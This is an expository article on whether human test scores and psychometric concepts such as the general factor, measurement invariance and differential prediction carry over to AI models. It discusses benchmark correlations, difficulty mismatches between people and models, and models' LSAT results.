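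Effort also matters. In Project TALENT, conscientiousness (being organized, responsible and persistent) had a corrected correlation of 0.22 with college grades, compared with 0.41 for g. The effects of effort and ability on grades mostly seem to add up, since the effect of g was 0.19 among students low in conscientiousness and 0.21 among those high in it. These results don't support the idea, which psychologists have sometimes proposed, that performance is motivation multiplied by ability, so that ability does little for someone who doesn't try.

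When the forecast also included high school grades, the weight on conscientiousness fell to 0.06. That fits the idea that high school grades predict graduation well partly because they reflect years of steady work. But the Project TALENT analysis included only people who had graduated, so it can't confirm this.

Finishing a degree also depends on money, health, family and work, which can weaken a forecast based on test scores. Suppose that 90 percent of students with high scores and 70 percent of those with low scores could pass all their courses, and that in each group 80 percent avoid a crisis that would force them to leave. Then 72 percent of the high scorers and 56 percent of the low scorers finish. If the two groups are the same size, the crises lower the correlation between score group and finishing from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the test and the students' abilities are unchanged.

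Money could affect completion in this way without explaining why scores predict grades. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Sackett and colleagues, which found that controlling for parents' socioeconomic status made little difference to the link between SAT scores and college grades. Burgoyne's team suspects that money for tutors and textbooks might still matter, but had no data on it.

### From differences between people to one mind

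Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. According to Schmank and colleagues, the theory of general intelligence (g) also holds that g is something inside each person that causes their performance. They argue that the data don't require this claim. Positive correlations between tests make a general factor mathematically inevitable, so finding one doesn't show that a general ability exists.

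Thomson's example has a general factor without a general ability. Factor analysis could also miss a general ability that every mind needs. Suppose everyone had exactly the same short-term memory. Every test might depend on it, and a person who lost it might fail them all, but it would contribute nothing to g because it wouldn't differ between people.

A correlation across people can run in the opposite direction from the correlation within one person. Students who finish an exam early may score higher than their classmates because strong students work faster, but any one of them might score lower by rushing. Similarly, a correlation between math and verbal scores across students doesn't mean that practicing algebra will improve a student's reading.

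A correlation between two tests doesn't determine how any one person will do on both. If two tests correlate at 0.5, about a quarter of the people in the top quarter on one will be in the bottom half on the other. Frey (2019) cites a related distinction by Hunt and Jaeggi between intelligence as how effectively someone thinks and intelligence as where someone stands relative to other people, and notes that the SAT mainly measures the second. A model's percentile is likewise a poor guide to how it reached its answers or what else it can do.

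Colleges can mostly ignore these problems, because a forecast based on earlier students' records can work whether g is a real ability or only a statistical summary. A forecast for an AI model would need evidence that the relevant skills are correlated across models, or direct evidence of how that model performs on the work in question.

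## How skills are correlated across AI models

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the correlations are often stronger than those psychologists find across people. A student's score is informative largely because students who are better at the tested skills tend to be better at untested ones too. A strong correlation across models doesn't by itself justify expecting the same untested skills from a model as from a student with the same score, because two skills can improve together from one model to the next while every model remains much better at one than the other.

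### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists do in people, but they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing AI, instead of mental tests.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) examined how scores on 12 tests were correlated across 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The researchers had started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and those no longer on the site. The tests covered math, reading, common sense and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 percent that the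 researchers give for people.

Some of this difference comes from better measurement. The models' tests had a median of 300 questions, more than most people could answer without getting tired, and a median reliability of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac think the reliability of ordinary intelligence subtests is 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability raises the average correlation to 0.75 for models and about 0.61 for people, so measurement error explains a little under half of the gap. The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest, because none of the 12 tests measured spatial skills, and people's scores on different verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60.

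Half of these models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, so they are a poor guide to today's best models. But newer data show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. A typical pair would correlate at about 0.75. With that correlation, predicting one benchmark score from another reduces the typical error by about a third, compared with 11 percent in the GRE example.

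Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger factor in a much smaller sample. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, grade-school math, competition math, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90 percent of it.

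This percentage depends partly on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests and a correlation of 0.475, which is typical of people, the share would be 58 percent. Using so few benchmarks therefore raises the share a little, but not nearly enough to reach 90 percent.

### Size, release date and developers' targets

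Suppose a researcher gives a vocabulary test to children aged 5 to 15 and measures their height. Vocabulary and height will correlate strongly, because older children are taller and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation might nearly disappear.

A sample of AI models has the same problem. Krakauer points out that early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which alone could give them shared strengths. And developers work to raise their models' scores on the benchmarks they know people watch.

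Release date alone can produce a high correlation between two benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line time trend explains 47 percent of the variance in grade-school math scores and 72 percent in graduate-level science scores, so their correlations with release date are 0.69 and 0.85. If the two benchmarks had nothing in common except that scores on both rose over time, their correlation would be the product of those numbers, 0.58.

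Krakauer checked for this by fitting a line to each benchmark:

score = a + b × release date + remainder

The remainder is how far a model scores above or below what its release date predicts. When he correlated the remainders, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. The two math and science benchmarks in the example above had the weakest remaining correlation, at 0.47. So release date explains part of the general factor, but models that score higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

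This check probably removes too little of the shared trend. Progress on some of the benchmarks followed an S-shaped curve, as Krakauer's own fits to the best scores over time show for general knowledge and graduate-level science. Subtracting a straight line leaves some of that shared curve in the remainders, where it looks like a correlation between skills.

Model size is a similar problem. In the study of 591 models, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, or 0.62 using ranks. If size affects scores only through the general factor, holding size constant would lower the average correlation from 0.73 to about 0.65.

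Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a larger effect in 4,395 models. The models had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and following a chain of logic. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that forecasts the score from the number of parameters, n:

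expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(ln n − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, β is the value of ln n at which a model scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α is how steeply the curve rises. Subtracting the expected score from the actual one leaves the part that size doesn't explain. After this step, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share fell from about 62 percent to about 49 percent.

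The remaining correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average for people, though the tests are different. It may still partly reflect scale, because developers can use different amounts of text and computing power to train models with the same number of parameters.

Kearns then built size into the factor analysis itself. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share. With size included, three factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was "illusory" and mostly a proxy for size.

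Another result in the thesis undercuts this conclusion. The new model also transforms the scores, stretching differences near the guessing level and near a perfect score. When Kearns applied the transformation without including size, the three main factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as with size included. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the split. The simpler comparison of correlations before and after subtracting the effect of size is better evidence. It shows that size matters but that a fairly strong general factor remains without it.

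The new model predicted performance on 19 tasks that Kearns had left out of the analysis. Its errors were lower than an existing method's on 12 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

If a reader knows nothing else about a model, a high score suggests that it is large or recent. Such models are better at most things, so the score helps predict the model's other skills even if these confounders explain the correlation. A reader who already knows the model's size and release date learns less from the score, so its incremental validity is lower.

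A more serious problem is that skills may be correlated because developers target them together. If every company is trying to improve its models at math, coding and science, scores on all three will rise together, but scores on a task that nobody is working on may not. A factor analysis of popular benchmarks can't detect this because the neglected tasks aren't in the data.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide a rough check with three tests adapted from psychology. One is Raven's matrices, with either visual patterns or strings of characters. In another, the test-taker must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening a box that can't contain one. The third is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated with the average of 11 standard benchmarks at 0.86. General strength therefore carried over to some unusual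 tasks, but scores on the visual matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this exception is only weak evidence that general strength doesn't always carry over.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. This table shows his results for each period on four benchmarks, excluding graduate-level science.

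| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training ever larger models on more data, and later began to specialize. Some built models that reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on coding or on using tools such as calculators and search engines.

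The last row covers only four models, so it is weak evidence that a general factor existed in that period and no basis for saying how strong it was. Krakauer tested his results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With the seven models of mid-2024, the first component reached 64 percent in about one shuffle in twenty. It would do so more often with four models. Krakauer himself treats the last row as descriptive.

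The fall from 92 to 80 percent is based on 15 models. If it is real, specialization and range restriction are both possible causes. In Krakauer's analysis that includes graduate-level science, average scores rose from 59 percent in the earlier period to 80 percent in the later one, which left less room for models to differ. Roughly halving the spread in general ability would by itself lower the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73. Krakauer argues that each period is too short for the time trend to matter, but the earlier one lasted 13 months, and competition math scores were rising by 34 points a year.

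Krakauer also reports that skills trade off against each other once he removes the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative, and the average is −0.24. This is mostly a result of how the factor is removed. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on others, which with five benchmarks produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if skills don't trade off.

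Among the pairs that stay positive, competition math correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and grade-school math with coding at 0.53. Models therefore seem to have smaller clusters of related skills below the general factor, as people do.

Range restriction also matters to anyone choosing among the best models. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.75 across all models, and scores on one of them are a third as spread out among the leading models as among all models. If the slope of the regression line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation among the leading models is 0.35. A benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones can therefore be a poor guide to which of two strong models is better at something else.

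### Correlation and skill profile

The correlation between two skills across models depends on how the models compare with one another on each skill. A skill profile is one model's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The correlation can be perfect even when the models' profiles look nothing like a person's. Suppose three models take two tests, and people who take both usually get about the same score on each.

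| Model | Test A | Test B | Test B forecast from the human pattern | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 70 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Third | 80 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

The correlation between the two tests across these models is exactly 1. The calculation first subtracts the group's average on each test, which is 70 on Test A and 20 on Test B. Both columns then become −10, 0 and 10, so the 50-point gap between the tests doesn't affect the correlation.

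The human pattern ranks the three models correctly on Test B but is wrong by 50 points about each of them. It would lead an employer to expect 80 percent from a model that manages 30. This is an extreme case of differential prediction. The regression line for models has the same slope as the human one but lies 50 points lower:

human pattern: Test B = Test A
model pattern: Test B = Test A − 50

The second line would give a forecast of 25 on Test B for a new model that scored 75 on Test A. The forecast would fail if the developer had trained the new model specifically for Test B, since a gap that held for three earlier models need not hold for the next. A gap this large would also raise the question of whether Test A measures the same ability in models as in people, a property called measurement invariance.

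Comparing a model's profile with a person's requires human results on the same tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. If people also averaged 70 on Test A and 20 on Test B, the models in the example would have a typical human profile despite their uneven scores.

### Uneven results in recent models

Haznitrama and colleagues report results for people and models on text and visual matrices, though from very few people. Their volunteers got 43 percent of the text matrices right in multiple-choice form, while people in an earlier study got 81 percent of the visual ones. Models generally did better on text, so someone who used the human pattern to predict a model's visual score from its text score would usually guess too high. For example, GPT-5 got 54 percent of the text matrices right, more than the volunteers did, and the human pattern would predict an even higher score on the visual ones.

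The box-searching task shows a similar difference. Researchers scored it from 0 to 1, with points off for missed tokens and pointless guesses. The 11 volunteers averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, with no significant difference between text and images. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one image version. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. People mainly have trouble remembering where they have looked, while models have trouble using information they already have, at least when it comes as a picture.

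The researchers also compared which versions of the tasks were hardest for each test-taker. The rank correlation between two people was typically 0.79. The correlation with people was also 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5, but it was near zero or negative for the other eight models. This is good evidence that most of these models had profiles unlike a person's, but 11 volunteers and three kinds of task are too few to establish how general the difference is. The two exceptions were also the top models in the comparison, so newer models may have more human-like profiles on these tasks.

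Some of a model's unevenness across tasks comes from inconsistency between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the box task over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single run could have made it look either nearly competent or unable to do the task.

Repeated attempts help separate bad luck from lasting weakness. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried each task five times. It repaired the memory-management code of the OCaml programming language all five times, drew samples from a statistical model successfully only twice, and never managed to install Windows 3.11, an operating system from the early 1990s. Few people could do the OCaml repair, but many office workers once installed Windows from disks. The benchmark's version of that job may be much harder than theirs was, so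 the contrast is suggestive at best.

Evidence from real work has the same limitation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well coding agents, models that carry out programming work over many steps, handle the company's own research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded without human help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

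*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as "shaky at writing core code", but people probably also find writing such code harder than watching a training run. The 54-point gap between the agents' success rates on the two tasks shows that success at one is a poor guide to the level of success at the other. Telling whether this profile differs from a person's would require engineers' success rates on the same assignments.

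Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may assign routine monitoring jobs but only the most awkward serving code. OpenAI similarly warned that the tasks researchers assigned to agents may have changed between March and October, the two months it compared. Over that period, success without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates rose by more than 20 percentage points, but the gap between them barely changed, from 10 points to 11. This resembles the pattern in the worked example, although these figures compare task lengths rather than separate skills.

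### In what sense the correlations differ

Scores on standard benchmarks correlate strongly across AI models, and a good part of the correlation remains after researchers remove the effects of release date or size. People sometimes say that models' skills aren't correlated the way human skills are, which is wrong if it means that a model's skill at one thing doesn't help predict its skill at another.

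Skills may be correlated across AI models for different reasons than they are across people. Companies build each new model to beat the last on a list of known benchmarks, which has no close parallel in how people come to differ in general ability (g). This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the factor analyses can't separate a shared ability from the effects of shared training data or shared benchmark targets.

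The best-supported version of the claim is that a score that goes with a certain level of some other skill in people can go with a very different level in a model, as the results on text and images show. An LSAT score of 170 is a reason to expect a model to do better at many other tasks than a model with a 150, especially if the two differ a lot in size or age. It is a much weaker reason to expect the model to do those tasks as well as a law student with a 170. To forecast how well the model will do them, one would need results for other recent models on both the LSAT and those tasks.

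## Whether the same score means the same thing for a person and a model

An LSAT score of 163 indicates the same ability in a person and a model only if the test works the same way for both. Researchers have defined this condition precisely and have standard methods for checking it, but they have only partly applied these methods to models. The results so far suggest that the condition doesn't hold well, because how hard people find a question is only loosely related to whether models get it wrong.

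### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues apply a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score on one question or on the whole test. ξ (xi) is the ability the test is meant to measure. The group is either people or models. F gives the probability of scoring at or below each possible value, and the vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds and we know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a model doesn't change the score we should expect.

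Researchers often check this with a simple equation for each question:

score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + error

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with ability. The intercept, α, is the average score of test-takers whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in both groups, and strong invariance also requires equal intercepts.

Suppose people with ability ξ average 50 + 10ξ on a set of reading questions, and models with ability ξ average 70 + 10ξ. The loadings are equal, so a ten-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap between two people. But the intercepts differ, so a score of 70 corresponds to an ability of 2 for a person and 0 for a model. If models instead averaged 50 + 20ξ, a ten-point gap between models would reflect half the difference in ability that it does between people.

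Nobody can observe ξ, so if every question were easier for models by the same amount, their answers would look the same as if they had more ability. Researchers therefore look for questions that are unusually easy or hard for one group compared with the rest of the test. This pattern is called differential item functioning, and *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sign of test bias.

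*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did such a check with languages as the groups, comparing models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, about 32 percent of the questions were significantly harder or easier in the other language than in English. A check on people and models would work the same way, but it would need question-by-question answers from both.

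### The case against giving human tests to AI

Sühr and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a test is more than a list of questions. Its makers decide what trait to measure, write questions, try them on a sample from a defined population and keep the ones that fit a statistical model of the trait. The scores then have a meaning for people like those in the sample. An AI model that takes the test also gets a score, but that alone doesn't show that the score means the same thing as a person's.

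A score could mean something different for a model than for a person if the questions relate differently to the trait in models, or if the trait poorly describes how models differ. Sühr and colleagues want evidence against both possibilities before anyone interprets a model's score as they would a person's. They also don't assume that a score means the same thing for every model. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law can raise a model's average much more than extra training in chemistry, even though knowledge of law is no better a sign of general intelligence.

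One demonstration uses a personality questionnaire. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 percent of the variance in their answers to that statement. When GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6 percent.

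This doesn't show that the SAT, GRE or LSAT fails in the same way. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, and 100 runs of one model are not much like 100 different people. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 100 times, most of the variation would be noise, so the loadings would probably be low. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. Across hundreds of different models, ability tests do load highly on a general factor, although those loadings could still differ from people's.

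Ability tests are also harder to pass by accident. Many personality scales include reversed statements, so someone who gives the same answer to everything ends up near the middle of the scale, where most people are. On a test with four options per question, that person would get about a quarter of the answers right. Sühr and colleagues give good reasons to check for invariance, but finding out whether ability tests have it requires data from those tests.

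### Equal totals from different questions

Here are an invented person and model who each get four questions out of six right.

| Question | Share of average people who get it right | Person | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | right | wrong |
| 2 | 73% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 62% | right | right |
| 4 | 38% | right | right |
| 5 | 27% | wrong | right |
| 6 | 12% | wrong | right |

Test-makers often use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

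P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In this statistical model, everyone with the same total gets the same ability estimate, whichever questions they missed. The person and the AI in the table would therefore get the same estimate. But among people of any given ability, the person's pattern of answers is about 400 times as common as the AI's.

Teachers can usually assume that a student who solves hard problems has mastered the easy ones. If a model had the pattern in the table, it would do much worse than its total score predicts in a course that kept returning to the basics.

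### Which questions models get wrong

The most relevant evidence comes from *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They had the models answer questions from the SAT, a Cambridge English reading exam and the US medical licensing exam, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for models. Separately, they showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult the question was. The table gives the rank correlations with difficulty for people.

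| Test | Questions | Difficulty from models' errors | Models' guesses about difficulty (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 1,338 | about 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | about 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

If the tests worked the same way for models and people, the correlations for errors would be close to 1, apart from noise and ceiling effects, both of which are present here. On 55 percent of the SAT Math questions and 76 percent of the medical ones, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so a question's difficulty ranking for the models often depends on one or two mistakes. The SAT questions also had only three difficulty labels (easy, medium and hard), but if the three groups were equal in size, that alone would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.94.

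Noise alone could lower the SAT Math correlation from 1 to 0.39 only if the reliability of the models' difficulty ranking were about 0.15. That reliability was probably much higher, since the models' scores on these questions ranged from 23 to 95 percent. So the mismatch is probably real, though smaller than the raw correlations suggest.

Many questions that were hard for people were easy for the models, but the reverse was rare. Among the questions in the hardest third for people, 32 percent of those on SAT Math and 70 percent of the medical ones were solved by nearly all the models. On each of the four tests, at most 1.3 percent of the questions in the easiest third for people were missed by more than half the models. As a group, then, these models did not show the invented model's pattern of failing easy questions while solving hard ones. Individual models might still have done so, because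 this count includes only questions that most of the models missed.

Other studies also find weak correlations. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 models with freely downloadable weights on 504 Cambridge reading questions and 549 questions on reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren. It correlated the probability that a model gave to each right answer with the share of people who chose it. The correlations were highest on intermediate-level Cambridge questions, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, and most of the others were weak. On some fourth-grade history questions they were negative, so models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that children found harder. The correlations were no higher for larger models than for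 smaller ones.

Säuberli and colleagues also compared which wrong options people and models chose. Only a few very large models, on one group of questions, matched people's choices better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally tempting. Teachers can often tell what a student has misunderstood from the wrong answer the student chose, but this result suggests that they shouldn't interpret a model's wrong answers the same way.

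In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 models answer 667 questions from a medical exam for doctors and 528 from one for physician assistants. Even for the model whose right and wrong answers best matched how difficult the questions were for people, the correlation was only 0.27 on each exam.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) largely avoid the problem of noise because they ranked the questions in each of six benchmarks using answers from more than 4,000 models. Their measures of human difficulty are weaker. They had no pass rates for people, so they used stand-ins such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of these were barely related to difficulty for models. The correlation for the number of steps was 0.49 in a set of grade-school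 math problems but −0.08 in a set of competition problems.

A high score doesn't make a model's answers more like a person's. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's answers on Brazil's national exam were the closest to people's, even though the other models outscored it in most subjects.

None of these studies had today's best models take the tests, and repeating them with those models might not help. GPT-5 answered 98 percent of the SAT Reading and Writing questions correctly in Li and colleagues' study, and frontier models do about as well on the LSAT. When models make so few mistakes, there is little to compare with people's answers. A useful check would need harder questions of the same kind and people's answers to them.

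### Models' guesses about difficulty

Some of the highest correlations in this research come from asking models to predict or imitate students, and they are easy to mistake for evidence about how well the models themselves do on the test. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate classrooms of students at different skill levels answering 631 math questions. The simulated pass rates correlated with the real ones at up to 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.82 in twelfth. Models that were weaker at math simulated the students more accurately.

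Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, did something similar with 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for a typical student's answers, the rank correlation with difficulty for the real students was 0.24. When they told the model which skills each imaginary student lacked, the correlation rose to 0.86. This is evidence that models have information about what students find hard, but it doesn't show that the same things are hard for models.

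Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty ratings only weakly predict which questions they get wrong. They paired questions a model had answered correctly with questions it had missed, and checked which the model had rated as harder. Models rated the missed question as harder only 56 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 67 percent of the time, where chance is 50. In the paper's table, models' errors match human difficulty about as well on average as their guesses do, although Li and colleagues say the errors match it less well. The errors do match less well for some of the better guessers, such as GPT-4.1, and on Xiong and colleagues' medical exams, where the best guesses reached 0.42 and 0.44.

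Better models aren't always better at guessing how hard a question is for people. GPT-5's guesses had an average correlation of 0.34 with actual difficulty for people, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for students.

### Whether one regression line fits both groups

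In 1968, the psychologist Anne Cleary set out the standard method for checking whether a test forecasts grades equally well for two groups. In her definition, a test is biased for a group if the shared regression line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for its members. Applied to students and models, the equation is:

grade = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × M + b₃ × (score × M) + error

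M is 0 for a student and 1 for a model. For students, the two terms with M are zero, so the intercept is b₀ and the slope is b₁. For models, the intercept is b₀ + b₂ and the slope is b₁ + b₃. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, one line fits both students and models, and if either is not zero, there is differential prediction.

Suppose the students' line is 0.7 + 0.002 × SAT total, which is close to the averages in College Board's study of 2017 entrants. This table compares it with two invented lines for models.

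| SAT total | Students | Models with a lower intercept | Models with a lower slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1400 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the third column, b₂ is −0.5, and subtracting half a grade point corrects every forecast. In the last column, b₂ is 0.9 and b₃ is −0.001. Each extra SAT point then adds half as much to the forecast for a model as for a student, so the correction grows with the score. Both cases give the same correction at 1400, so telling them apart requires data from models with lower scores.

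To estimate these lines, researchers would need many models that had taken the test under standard conditions and then done the same graded coursework as students. Suppose 25 models' grades scatter around their line by 0.5 points, and the students' line is already well known. If the models' SAT totals have a standard deviation of 200, about the same as students', the standard error of the slope is 0.5 / (200 × √25), or 0.0005, which is just small enough to detect a slope half as steep as the students'. If the models all score near the top, with a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is five times as large, and the slope estimate is too imprecise to be useful. The average gap between models and students would be much easier to measure, with a standard error of about 0.1 in either case.

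The effective number of models may also be smaller than it looks. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. Researchers would also have to decide whether a test-taker is a model, a single run of a model, or a model with a particular set of instructions.

Measurement invariance would not guarantee that a single line predicts grades from scores for both students and models. Grades depend on things the test doesn't measure, and a model might match a student's reasoning but lose track of a semester-long project. Scores also contain error. If the SAT has a reliability of 0.9 in both groups, the best estimate of the ability behind a 1400 lies nine tenths of the way from the group's average to 1400. That is 1365 for students who average 1050, and 1410 for models that average 1500. The models would therefore earn grades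 about 0.1 grade points higher than students with the same score.

### Scores without human traits

Some uses of a score require less than Sühr and colleagues ask for in the strictest version of their position. If a model finds the flaw in an LSAT argument and the question didn't leak into its training data, that is direct evidence that it can do that task, whether or not it has anything like human reasoning ability. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on such tests can give insight into what models can do.

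It is less clear how far this evidence extends beyond the exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on those problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which models struggle with. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can affect models' answers.

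Scores can also be useful for forecasting even if they don't measure a human trait. Sühr and colleagues describe research that rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed almost the same. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two models on a similar task. They add, however, that later work found stable rankings only among models trained on the same data. People and models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats the average student on one task may not do so on another.

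### A theory of abilities or a record of forecasts

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes for a test to measure something. In one answer, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a trait gets its meaning from a nomological network, a theory of how it relates to other traits and to things people can observe. For example, a theory of reasoning might predict that good reasoners do well on syllogisms and number sequences and tend to have good working memory. Researchers then check whether scores on a reasoning test have the predicted correlations.

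Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt this approach and build the network before the benchmark. He prefers it to Denny Borsboom's causal account, in which the trait must exist and cause the differences in scores, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Freiesleben would start from a theory of human abilities, since readers will interpret the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and revise the theory where models differ. Testing such a network should be easier with models than with people, who can't sit through dozens of tests.

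Sühr and colleagues also want such networks, and they warn of circularity. If a new intelligence benchmark correlates with older ones, all of them might measure little more than the computing power used in training. They therefore want claims about machine intelligence to rest on strong correlations with indicators of the human trait.

A purely predictive standard requires only that scores have forecast the outcome accurately for similar models in the past. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's account of validity is similar in that the evidence must support a particular use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their account provides little help in working out what a test measures. This is a serious problem for claiming that a model can reason, but a much smaller one for forecasting its grade in a statistics course.

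The predictive standard therefore seems sufficient for forecasting grades, and Sühr and colleagues' demands seem to go further than necessary. But a record of forecasts covers only the kinds of models and courses in it. If the record comes from models that worked alone, it can't show whether the old line still applies to a new model that can run code and search the web. Finding out would require either new grades or a theory of which abilities the tools replace.

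## AI models' test scores compared with their course grades

Recent AI models score at or near the top of the LSAT and mostly earn grades in the A range on law school exams. A student with such a score would be expected to earn roughly the same grades. But this is weak evidence that LSAT scores predict models' grades, because different models took the LSAT and the exams, and the best LSAT scores are almost identical. In an engineering course and in first-year mathematics, versions of ChatGPT came close to the students' average overall but scored well above it in some parts and well below it in others.

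### LSAT scores at the ceiling

Ku gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT. Every model's training data ended before LSAC released that test, so none could have memorized its 77 questions. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models might have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | April 2025 test | Older tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0 | 97.2 |
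| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 93.2 |
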